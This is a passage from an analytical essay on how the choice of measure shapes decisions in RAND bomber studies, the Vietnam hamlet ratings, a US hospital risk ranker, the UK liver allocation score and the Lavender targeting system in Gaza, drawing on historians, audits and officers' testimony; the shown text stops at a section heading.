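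Analysts also had to choose a measure. The earliest discussion of this criterion problem that Watts knows of is *What Is the Best System?*, a RAND paper from January 1951 by Hitch and five colleagues. Hitch (1953) then presented the problem to the wider profession in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*. He complained that analysts usually adopted as their objective "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind". If several came to mind, they tried them all and compromised between the results, or let a commander do so. Hitch wrote that an analyst with the wrong measure was answering the wrong question, and that quantitative methods could then be worse than useless to the client.

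Three years later, in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, Hitch (1956) suspected that analysts avoided the subject because choosing a measure involves value judgements, which they considered unscientific and therefore not quite respectable. They worked on models and computing techniques instead, although in his experience the results depended far more on the measure. Some let the customer choose it. Others listed every measure they could think of and had a computer find the best option for each. They then took something like a majority vote, or gave all the conflicting answers to a customer who understood even less about what they implied. This is one insider's opinion, not a survey, but Hitch was well placed to form it as head of RAND's economics division.

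Even a measure that seems to fit a small problem can harm the larger aim. In an example that Hitch took from a colleague's lecture, analysts judge the screen of warships around a convoy by how likely it is to keep submarines out. By that measure, the best plan may be to keep every ship in harbour. If the navy rules that out, the next best plan is to crowd the warships around a few convoys. But then too few cargo ships may cross the Atlantic, and the purpose of the screens was to get them across.

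Hitch concluded from this that the measure for a small problem must be consistent with the larger aim, and that analysts should be wary of any measure that needs repeated constraints to stop it from giving absurd answers. A ranking system that ignores civilians and relies on a civilian casualty limit to block the worst strikes already needs one such constraint.

Analysts cannot simply avoid small problems. *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean, 1953), a lecture that elaborated on Hitch's paper, explained that governments and companies divide decisions between departments because nobody can compare every option at once. Each department then works towards a proxy for the larger aim. For example, a manufacturer's delivery department might look for the cheapest way to get spare parts to customers within 48 hours, even if this raises the cost of delivering everything else.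 The company may then make less money even though the department has become more efficient by its own test.

Hitch had no general solution. He suggested that analysts look to economic theory for guidance, and *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation* applied that suggestion to how an army divides its resources. He thought money could serve as a common measure in some problems but was irrelevant in many military ones. Sometimes an analyst could find or invent an option that did well on every measure. When decision-makers wanted different things, Hitch advised analysts to say that the choice depended on the goal, recommending one system for an air force that can do A and another for an air force that can do B. This resembles Jeffrey's advice that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide. By 1955, after eight years of work on the problem, RAND had found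 rules about which measures to avoid but few about which to choose.

Some of his colleagues doubted that the work was useful at all. Alchian and Kessel (1954), in *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, warned that systems analyses, RAND's name for these larger studies, could do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft unless the Air Force used them in a different environment from the one at the time. Hitch defended the method by arguing that generals and members of Congress faced the same problem when they argued without numbers. He said they could obscure it in a clever debate, but admitted that a clever analyst could obscure it too. Wohlstetter (1958), in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, added that analysts have to write down their assumptions, which makes omissions somewhat easier to spot. He took the frequent complaints about RAND's assumptions as a sign that people could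 at least see them.

Wohlstetter also observed that "one man's means is another man's objective." The Air Force had asked contractors to place the buildings on some US bases close together to save money on roads and plumbing. The contractors treated compactness as the goal, while for the Air Force it was a means, and a war planner might have objected that one bomb could then destroy the whole base. Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, went further, arguing that there is no essential difference between means and ends. He wrote that analysts would have to clarify objectives themselves and give up the false hope that some authority would supply them.

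### Paxson's bomber study

Much of this thinking followed an embarrassment at RAND. In March 1950, RAND completed a study of how to bomb the Soviet Union. Edwin Paxson, who had done operations research for the Eighth Air Force during the war, led the study. He assumed a fixed budget and amount of material for atomic bombs, and looked for the bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage in a single first strike. His team compared about 400,000 combinations and recommended turboprops (propeller aircraft with turbine engines), although the Air Force was already buying jets.

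Historians differ on how the study treated the lives of the crews. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, which draws on RAND's archives, writes that it gave them no weight because the analysts saw no way to quantify them. Speaking to Marketplace (2019), he recounted that the Air Force asked RAND whether it had thought about the pilots and crews, and RAND replied that it had not known how to put a number on them. Watts, citing the study's own summary, lists three measures:

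- damage for a fixed cost, regardless of losses
- damage per pound of aircraft lost
- damage per aircrew lost

A footnote in Banzhaf's paper mentions an alternative model that minimized lives lost per unit of damage. The two accounts are compatible if the main calculation gave crews' lives no value and the alternative counted no other loss. Neither calculation included a figure for how many dollars to spend to save a crew. The Air Force would have needed that figure to choose between a cheap fleet with heavy losses and an expensive one with lighter losses. Paxson's team had tried several measures without working out how to combine them, a practice Hitch later criticised.

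In Watts's account, the best aircraft on the third measure, damage per aircrew lost, was also a turboprop, though a heavier one of about 170,000 pounds instead of 107,000. This casts doubt on part of Banzhaf's explanation, that RAND chose cheap propeller aircraft over jets because it ignored the crews. A score that combined money and lives might have favoured some other aircraft, but neither historian reports such a score.

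Other assumptions clearly favored the cheap aircraft. Because the study allowed for only one strike, a bomber that came home had no further value. The budget was small by the Air Force's standards but large relative to the supply of bomb material. The RAND economist Jack Hirshleifer complained in 1950 that this encouraged buying decoys, which carried no bombs and did little except draw fire.

Ratios also ignore scale, as McKean illustrated in 1964 with an example that Watts reproduces. A bombing system that destroys 10 targets for $1 billion has a better ratio than one that destroys 200 for $50 billion, but the cheaper system might "merely invite and lose a war inexpensively". Damage per crew lost also rates a raid that destroys 5 targets and loses 1 crew the same as one that destroys 500 and loses 100.

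The Air Force rejected the recommendation. Banzhaf describes its leaders, many of them former pilots, as apoplectic, partly because the plan would have involved high casualties. Watts reports different objections. General George Kenney of the Air University wrote in June 1950 that he was dismayed by "budget" bombers, and his staff argued that jets would do better if the Air Force had more money or made repeated strikes. Some officers on a planning board, however, sympathised with the study's emphasis on economy.

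Hirshleifer wrote in his memo that the main question was whether to count costs in dollars, crews or planes, which confirms that people at RAND were arguing about crews at the time. The memo does not show how much this mattered to Air Force leaders, who had ordered 87 jet bombers in November 1948, more than a year before Paxson finished. The case for cheap bombers had depended on a tight budget, but after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the US defence budget rose from about $14 billion to more than $47 billion in a year. Systems analysis survived, partly because Air Force officers found its apparent rigour useful in their fight with the Navy over money.

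### The price of a crew

The dispute led RAND's economists to look for the implied price of a life. Hirshleifer wrote that a man might cost $10,000 to replace, but the Air Force might still prefer to lose $15,000 of equipment to save him. He argued that planners should value the man at the most the Air Force would give up to save him. The 1951 paper applied the same idea to whole bombing plans. Analysts would show commanders only the plans that no alternative could beat on both money and lives, and the commanders' choice would imply "a definite exchange ratio between lives and dollars".

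Hitch and his five co-authors wanted to learn this ratio early enough for designers to use it, but thought this was probably impossible for bombers. By 1960 Hitch and McKean preferred to show the tradeoffs without a general figure for the value of a life, because they did not believe a valid one existed.

Jack Carlson, a former Air Force fighter pilot, calculated two such prices in his 1963 doctoral thesis, which Banzhaf describes. The first came from the Air Force's instructions on when to eject from an aircraft with a particular control fault. The instructions saved pilots but lost more aircraft, which implied that a pilot's life was worth at least $270,000. The second came from an escape capsule for the B-58 bomber, which the Air Force first expected to cost $80 million to design. The decision to build it implied a minimum value per life of between $1.17 million and $9 million, depending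 on cost overruns and the number of lives saved. All these figures are minimums, so they do not contradict each other. The Air Force could make both decisions without stating any of them.

Watts thinks the strike in Paxson's study was probably similar to the one in a 1949 war plan, which called for 133 atomic bombs on industrial sites in 70 Soviet cities. Neither he nor Banzhaf reports any measure that counted the people living in those cities. The omission of American aircrews caused trouble because former pilots read the results and protested, but neither history mentions a similar protest about Soviet civilians.

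### Damage without fire

Analysts also had to decide what counted as damage. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden argues that for decades US planners estimated nuclear damage from blast and left out fire, although fires from a large weapon can destroy a much wider area. She traces this to the Second World War, when American air planners aimed to destroy particular factories with explosives. Their organisations hired people who understood blast, gathered data on it and developed ways to predict it, then applied these methods to nuclear weapons. Fire received less money and attention, so it remained harder to predict, which seemed to justify leaving it out.

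Hitch had blamed analysts for choosing their measures casually. Eden describes skilled people who worked carefully for years on the effect they already knew how to measure, but the omission remained.

Defenders of estimating bomb damage from blast alone argue that fire was too uncertain to predict, since it depends on factors such as the weather and the contents of buildings. A planner who must be sure of destroying a factory has good reason to count only on blast. But the same estimate will be too low when used to predict how many people the bomb will kill, because it leaves out deaths from fire.

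### When a different measure changed a decision

Old papers record people's reasons and disagreements, but they seldom show whether a better measure would have changed a decision. The Air Force would probably have bought jets regardless of what Paxson concluded.

In 1954, Albert Wohlstetter and three colleagues at RAND published a study of bomber bases. The Air Force had asked where to put its overseas bases, given factors such as terrain and climate. Wohlstetter realised that the bases would become more vulnerable to attack as Soviet forces grew. He therefore compared whole systems of bases by vulnerability, as well as by cost, distance from targets and expected bomber losses over Soviet territory. According to a RAND colleague whom Watts cites, the study made the bomber force more secure and saved $1 billion in planned construction.

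Watts acknowledges that he did not pick his cases at random. Historians also tend to learn of an omission because somebody objected to it, and to miss those that nobody noticed. Researchers therefore cannot tell from archives how often a missing consideration changed what armed forces did. To estimate that, they need records of many similar decisions, such as those that followed from the scores US forces gave to hamlets in the Vietnam War.

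## Statistical studies of scores and their consequences

In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam began grading South Vietnam's hamlets from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). At first, American district advisers chose the grades by judgement. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets, so the US hired a consulting firm to design a formula. By 1970 air planners were using the resulting grades to help decide where to bomb.

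The computer tapes survived because of a subpoena in a lawsuit involving IBM. Dell and Querubin (2017) used them in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* to study how the scores affected the bombing and how the bombing affected the hamlets.

### How the hamlet score worked

Advisers and South Vietnamese officials answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, some monthly and some quarterly. A program sorted most of the questions into 19 topics and scored each topic separately. It started with an equal probability that a hamlet belonged to each of five classes, A to E, and revised those probabilities after each answer using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from evidence. An A counted for 5 points and an E for 1, and the topic score was the average of these points, weighted by the probabilities.

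If the answers on one topic gave a hamlet a 60% chance of being an A, a 30% chance of being a B and a 10% chance of being a C, the topic score was 4.5, which the program rounded up to 5. If the chances were 59%, 31% and 10%, the score was 4.49, which the program rounded down to 4. The program then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one rating. When it combined two scores, it averaged them and rounded down, so a 5 and a 4 made a 4. A shift of one percentage point on one topic could therefore lower a hamlet's rating from A to B.

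Planners could not notice this. In a VoxEU article, Dell and Querubin explain that computers of the time could not spare the capacity to save or print the unrounded scores, so planners saw only whole numbers. A hamlet that had just missed an A and one that had barely avoided a C both appeared as a B.

The formula also needed an estimate of how likely each answer was in each class of hamlet. These estimates were the weights that determined how far an answer moved the score. For at least one topic, the designers surveyed field officers to get them. The officers disagreed widely, so the designers threw out the most extreme replies and averaged the rest. The estimates were classified, and the advisers who answered the 169 questions did not know them.

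Rounding down makes sense in a system for monitoring a war, because it guards against reporting progress too early. But when planners used the same rating to choose targets, rounding down made doubtful hamlets more likely to be bombed, because it gave them the lower rating. Dell and Querubin do not report that anyone reconsidered the rounding when planners began using the rating this way.

### Hamlets on either side of a rounding point

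Planners targeted places where the insurgency was already strong, so the higher number of insurgents in bombed hamlets is, on its own, weak evidence of what the bombing did. Dell and Querubin avoided this problem by comparing hamlets whose unrounded scores fell just below and just above a rounding point. They found the formula's classified estimates among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington, recalculated the scores that the mainframe had discarded, and measured how far each hamlet's score was from the nearest change of grade. The comparison covers about 12,200 hamlets.

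Hamlets just below and just above a rounding point were alike in security, government and earlier bombing before the program assigned the ratings. In the following quarter, the share of months with strikes in or near populated areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below the point. The average share was 28%, so a difference of a hundredth of a point in a score nobody saw could raise a hamlet's exposure to bombing by about a fifth.

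The size of the gap depended on which two grades were compared. The worst-scoring A hamlets had about a 5% chance of being hit in a given month, and the best-scoring B hamlets had about a 10% chance. The chance rose from about 55% to nearly 75% between D and E, though only 3% of the hamlets were near that boundary. There was no gap between C and D.

In a pilot run in 1969, the computer calculated the ratings, but nobody sent them to planners. If some hidden feature of the hamlets just below the rounding points had attracted the bombs, those hamlets should have suffered more bombing after the 1969 ratings too. Instead, the estimated difference was 1.6 percentage points in the opposite direction, well within the margin of error. Advisers could hardly have moved hamlets across a rounding point, because they knew neither the formula's estimates nor the unrounded scores.

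The ratings also had no detectable immediate effect on where ground troops, naval forces or development teams went. Dell and Querubin therefore attribute later differences between the two groups to bombing, although their main measure also includes artillery fire.

### What the bombing did

Dell and Querubin estimated the effect of bombing by dividing the later difference in an outcome by the difference in bombing. Until the US withdrew, the share of months with bombing was 4.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a rounding point than in those just above. Their estimates imply that a guerrilla squad was active about 4.5 points more often in the hamlets just below. The ratio implies that bombing in every month would have raised squad activity by roughly 100 points, and that bombing at the average rate, 26% of months, raised it by 27. The table shows the estimated effect of moving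 from no bombing to that average.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Estimated change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Village has an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political branch is active | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 |
| Children have access to primary school | 88% | −16 |
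| Households take part in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 |

The US wanted fewer insurgents and a working South Vietnamese state, and on these estimates bombing near hamlets set back both aims. The guerrilla squads were made up of local people, so the rise suggests that bombing produced new insurgents rather than just moving existing ones. Dell and Querubin also found little sign that neighbouring areas became safer.

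Grievance is a likely reason. Half the bombs dropped by the F-105, a common aircraft, landed more than 447 feet from their target, so pilots could hit a village but not single out the fighters in it. When RAND interviewed about 2,400 Viet Cong defectors and prisoners in the 1960s, those who had joined voluntarily reported grievances against the government more often than those the Viet Cong had conscripted. Lost livelihoods may have contributed too, but the economic effects were weaker and slower to appear.

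The direction of these effects is better established than their size. The figures extrapolate from a gap of 4.4 points to one of 26, about six times as large. The estimate for guerrilla squads has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 49 points. Some results lose statistical significance when Dell and Querubin fit curves to the data instead of straight lines, though the estimates stay similar.

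Most of the outcomes come from the same questionnaires as the score, and advisers might have exaggerated Viet Cong activity to justify the strikes or played it down to make the strikes look effective. But surveys by Vietnamese interviewers and military records of where US forces later had to fight showed effects in the same direction. South Vietnamese officials kept up the questionnaires for a year after the Americans left, and the estimated effect on security in that year was statistically indistinguishable from the earlier estimate.

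### A loop between the score and the strikes

Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its score after the next quarter's questionnaire and made further bombing more likely. The way a score happened to be rounded could therefore affect a hamlet for years.

The score seems to have tracked the decline in security correctly, so Goodhart's law does not explain the failure. Planners went wrong by responding to the decline with more of the bombing that had caused it. A planner who saw a B become a C could not tell from the rating whether the Viet Cong had moved in by themselves or whether last quarter's bombs had helped them recruit. He could easily have taken the lower grade as proof that he had been right to bomb.

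The score estimated how insecure a hamlet was, but to choose targets well, planners needed to know how a strike would change its security. Bombing can make even a very insecure hamlet less secure. As Dell and Querubin describe it, the formula had no term for the effect of a strike or for the number of civilians it would kill.

### What the hamlet study leaves open

Planners considered the score along with regional goals, the safety of friendly troops, the positions of combat battalions and enemy movements. They would have bombed an important target whatever its rating if they had good intelligence about it, so the estimates cover only hamlets where the rating changed the decision. Such cases may have been common, because more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to current intelligence, and corps commanders planned most of them in advance under a fixed quota. Until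 1968 planners had to answer a detailed list of questions before assigning an aircraft, but as the air war grew the Air Force shortened the procedure so that planners could assign more aircraft.

The study also does not measure what planners valued. A planner who sent aircraft to a C hamlet may have cared little about the people there, or he may have believed, wrongly, that bombing would free them from the Viet Cong. The data would look the same in either case. Some officials openly defended harsh methods. Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, wanted "a ruthless projection to the peasantry" of the government's power, and US leaflets warned villagers that sheltering the Viet Cong would bring death from the sky. The rating did not conceal these stated choices, but planners could not tell from it how close each hamlet had come to a different grade, or whether earlier strikes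 had lowered its score.

Other wartime measures had more obvious faults. The Army judged its progress partly by enemy dead and ammunition used, and the Air Force by flights and tons of bombs. Judging units by enemy dead rewards them for reporting dead civilians as fighters. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined whether the body count had encouraged troops to break the rules on when they could fire, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation. This was an official's judgement about incentives, and it included no comparison, like the one between hamlets, that could show how many deaths resulted.

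### A hospital ranker that predicted cost

American hospitals have faced a milder form of the same problem. Many run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose who gets them. Ideally it would pick the patients who would benefit most, but benefit is hard to predict. Hospitals therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers look for a proxy for need in patients' records.

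In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used commercial ranker of this kind. They had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital, the data behind the scores, and the patients' later diagnoses, test results and bills. They also knew the label the ranker was trained to predict, which was the cost of each patient's care in the coming year.

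The score predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores, and at that cutoff Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. At a given score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function.

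The ranker did not use race as an input. The gap arose because hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. Someone who needs care but doesn't receive it costs little, so a model that predicts cost correctly will rank that person too low.

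Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how much this mattered by simulation. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The share of Black patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not do exactly this, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted.

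### Changing the label

As a more practical test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on different labels, with the same method and the same kinds of input, and again left out race. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays that better care might avoid, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the top 3% of patients chosen by each model.

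| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

When a hospital switches from the cost label to the illness label, the patients it selects account for 4.3 percentage points more of the chronic illness and 4.4 points less of the spending, and the share of them who are Black nearly doubles. A developer who looked only at illness and spending might consider the labels almost interchangeable. Each label is defensible, since the programmes exist partly to save money and partly to keep people well. Choosing between them was still a value choice, and the industry had largely made it by habit. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading products, including this one, it judged their accuracy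 by how well they predicted cost.

Doctors had a chance to correct the ranking. The software referred everyone in the top 45% to their own doctor, who saw further information and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and Obermeyer and colleagues could not distinguish that difference from chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors' review left most of the gap, though they may not be solely responsible, because administrative rules also affected who could join.

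The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The company and the researchers then kept the model and inputs but changed the label to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They tested this on existing records and were still working on a better version when the paper appeared, so the result does not show how many patients eventually received different care.

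Obermeyer and colleagues could discover this because the hospital recorded the health of patients at every score, including those the programme turned away. Investigators are unlikely to have such records for a targeting system, though its label might be just as misleading. For example, a model trained on people an army has already investigated may learn to predict whom the army tends to investigate.

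### The UK liver score

Both the hamlet rating and the hospital ranker scored how bad a situation was and left users to assume that acting on the worst cases would do the most good. The UK's scheme for allocating donated livers is designed to predict how much good a transplant would do.

Before 2018, region determined which transplant centre received a donated liver, and the centre usually gave it to the patient in greatest need. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the health service considered for a national scheme. Giving livers to the sickest patients would keep deaths on the waiting list low, but some of those patients would not live long afterwards. Giving them to the people likely to live longest after surgery would get the most use from each liver, but would leave the sickest to die. The service chose the third goal, a mixture of the first two that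 it calls transplant benefit.

When a suitable liver becomes available, a computer predicts how each adult on the list would fare over the next five years with that liver and without it. The difference between the two predictions is the patient's score, and the patient with the highest score receives the offer. The scheme covers livers from donors who died from brain injury, which make up about half of the total. Centres still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts stopped first. Children and people with sudden liver failure have separate priority lists.

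The five-year limit can greatly disadvantage younger patients. In an invented case, two patients need the same liver. A 30-year-old would live for 2 years without a transplant and 35 with one, and a 65-year-old would live for 6 months without and 12 years with. Over a lifetime, the transplant would give the younger patient 33 more years and the older one 11.5. A count that stops at five years gives no weight to the 30 years the younger patient might live after that. The younger patient then gains 3 years and the older one 4.5, so the liver goes to the older patient.

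Real patients show much the same pattern. The formula gave a median benefit of 1,317 days to people aged 60 or over who were assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit between 2002 and 2023, and 706 days to those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups were equally ill by standard measures of liver disease. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same, at 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger. Neither figure could have been much higher, because the formula counts only five years, or about 1,826 days. Nearly all of the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger.

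In practice, the limit makes the benefit score act rather like a measure of who will die soonest. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer before they were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, while many younger ones had to become critically ill before they could expect one. The American and continental European schemes, which rank by severity of disease, did not favour either age group.

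The score stops counting at five years, when 83% of adults who have a planned first transplant are still alive, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025*. One argument for this limit is that doctors find it hard to predict survival after a transplant even over five years, and a longer forecast would rest on fewer patients and older forms of treatment. Another is that younger patients have more time to wait for another liver, if they really can survive for longer without one. Lynn Eden's bomb-damage planners had also left out an effect because they found it hard to predict. In both cases, the omission amounts to an estimate of zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

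### What the audits measured

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, has monitored it since it began. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, reported that in the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplants did not worsen. They concluded that the scheme had met its objectives.

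Later figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, covers patients who joined the list up to September of that year. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining. Afterwards, the figure ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year. These years are hard to compare because the pandemic temporarily closed several centres. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly.

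The age mix of people receiving livers from brain-injury donors changed by more than chance would explain, although the median age of adults joining the list stayed between 54 and 56. Livers had moved from younger patients to older ones. An audit of waiting-list deaths and one-year survival can't detect what younger patients lose from this shift, because a young patient who receives a liver late, or who dies at 40 instead of 70, affects those figures no more than anyone else. The audits tested the scheme over roughly the same short period that its score uses.

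NHS Blood and Transplant has also recorded changes to the ranking that a patient would be unlikely to notice. In September 2019 an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. It altered how many patients appeared as candidates for a liver and who came first, and staff took eight days to remove it. In October 2022 statisticians updated the estimates behind the score. In May 2023, after a committee discussion, the service set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer, although inpatient status had helped to predict survival in the statistical model. This decision also changed who came first, but unlike with the accident, there was someone who could be asked to justify it.

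The score cannot estimate a benefit in the usual way for patients with some conditions, and the scheme ranks them by how long they have waited. The computer makes a random draw that sends about one liver in ten to this smaller group and the rest to everyone else. Someone had to choose that proportion, but anyone can understand it and argue that it should be higher.

### The health service's response

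The service opened a formal review of the scheme and in 2025 asked patients whether its goals were right. In its guide for participants, the British Liver Trust set out in plain language the arguments for and against need, usefulness and benefit, and acknowledged that benefit is the hardest of the three to measure.

Some patients also wanted a clearer explanation of the formula. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asked for one, along with an independent review of the score, on the grounds that patients could not tell how much weight each factor carried. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts. In *NLOS*, its reply to the review committee's recommendations, the charity strongly agreed that the scheme had to change. It said that people with the disease waited longer than others and that the score did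 not reflect how ill they were.

These complaints show that publishing a goal can still leave a tradeoff partly unstated. Patients could read that the scheme was designed to produce the greatest benefit over five years. Few could have worked out from this that a 30-year-old might need to be much sicker than a 65-year-old to receive the same offer.

NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) reports that by late 2025 its statisticians were helping to evaluate and carry out any changes that the review required. The service is also sponsoring a three-year study of whether patients' social and demographic backgrounds affect their chances of joining the list, receiving an offer and surviving (Health Research Authority, *Equity of access to liver transplantation in the UK (EquiLT-UK) v1*). By examining who joins the list, the study covers a stage before scoring that an audit of the ranking alone would miss.

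## Officers' accounts of AI target lists in Gaza

Researchers could recalculate the hamlet ratings and the hospital scores because they had the original records. Nobody outside the Israeli army has published comparable records for Lavender, so most of what the public knows about its use comes from people who worked with it. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), written for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, draws on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza and used AI to produce targets.

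In the officers' account, the army made the most important choice, whom to count as a target, before any software ranked anyone. In earlier wars, "human target" meant a senior operative whom the army might kill at home even with civilians nearby. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of the person's seniority, find his address and establish when he was there. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, in which militants killed around 1,200 people and abducted 240, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target, whatever his rank. The list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands. The army had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, and it turned to software to find them.

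### How the rating works

Lavender rates almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100. The officers said the rating represents how likely a person is to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

In February 2023, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool of this kind at a conference in Tel Aviv, where he was identified only as Colonel Yoav. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* lists the steps he gave. His unit started from known groups, worked out their close personal connections, calculated features, ranked the results and set thresholds, then used intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm. He said the new methods had helped produce 200 new targets during ten days of fighting in May 2021. Human Rights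 Watch believes he was describing either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

The technique is positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both kinds, such as emails people have marked as spam or genuine. In positive-unlabelled learning, developers have examples of only one kind, in this case people whom the army already suspects of belonging to an armed group. Everyone else is unlabelled, a mixture of civilians and fighters the army doesn't know about. The model learns which features distinguish the known suspects, and is then used to find people with those features in the rest of the population. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who has commanded Unit 8200, suggests features for a similar "target machine", including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

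What such a model learns most directly is the chance that a person with certain features is already on the army's list. Turning this into the chance that the person is a fighter takes a further assumption. Suppose that of every 100 people with a certain calling pattern, 20 are on the list. If the list contains a quarter of all fighters, about 80 of the 100 should be fighters. If it contains half of all fighters, only 40 should be. In general,

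probability of being a fighter = probability of being on the list ÷ share of all fighters on the list.

A threshold of 0.6 would flag these people in one case and not in the other, even though the data are the same. The formula also requires that everyone on the list is a fighter, and that the listed fighters resemble the unlisted ones. The second condition looks doubtful here. If the army had identified mostly senior fighters, a model trained on them may have learned how commanders use their phones, which could be a poor way to identify recruits.

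Nobody outside the army knows whether Lavender's developers made this correction or what share they assumed. In *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”*, an interview about their legal and technical study of Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) describe the rating as a statistical likeness to known cases, converted to a scale of 1 to 100. If they are right, the rating is not a calibrated probability.

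### Who counted as an operative

One of Abraham's sources had worked with the team that trained Lavender. He said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and trained the system on data about employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The training data included civil defence workers, whose job is rescue and firefighting.

If the model learns from such a label that a rescue worker's calls are typical of an operative, it will also give high ratings to other people who make similar calls, perhaps because they drive ambulances or repair water pipes. The source argued that even someone who thought the ministry's staff deserved to die should worry that their communication profiles would lead the model to civilians. Another officer asked whether a man counts as an operative if he helps Hamas without a salary, or if he left years ago.

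The loose label is the clearest unstated tradeoff in the testimony. A broad label finds more people on the fringes of Hamas but also marks more civilians, and an officer who saw only a rating could not tell that anyone had made that choice. The account of the loose label comes from one man, though other officers reported errors consistent with it. They said that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative.

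Even with a perfect label, the rating would be only a proxy for the military advantage of an attack. The army holds that any member of an armed group's military wing is a lawful target, so predicting membership makes sense for deciding whom it may attack. But a commander can tell little from membership about what an attack would achieve. A new recruit who is careless with his phone might score 95, and a rocket engineer who avoids phones might score 60. The rating therefore doesn't give a commander a measure of military advantage to use in judging proportionality.

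The officers understood this limitation. One was surprised by orders to bomb a house to kill an unimportant foot soldier, and he called such people "garbage targets". He still considered attacking them more ethical than the army's practice of evacuating tower blocks and destroying them as a deterrent.

### A lower threshold on slow days

Officers had to keep finding people to strike. B., a senior officer who used Lavender, said that on a day without enough targets above the usual rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold." His superiors shouted at the staff for more targets. When the army broadened its definition of an operative, he said, the system flagged police and civil defence personnel who did not really endanger soldiers. He thought it would be a shame to waste bombs on them.

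In the opinion essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) writes that the demand for more targets came from Israel's top leadership. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting held about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November, 35 days into the war, the army reported having struck 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

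Under the threshold rule, each time the officers lowered the threshold, they accepted more wrongly marked people for every fighter found. B. gave no sign that anyone had reconsidered how bad a wrong killing was. The officers knew they had lowered the threshold, and roughly why that was worse, but none mentioned a measurement of how many more civilians were marked as a result.

Relatively junior officers could make similar decisions alone. One said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 names to the software that tracked targets to their homes. This made sense to him at the time, but he later thought it was a serious decision that nobody at a high level had made.

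### What "90 per cent accurate" meant

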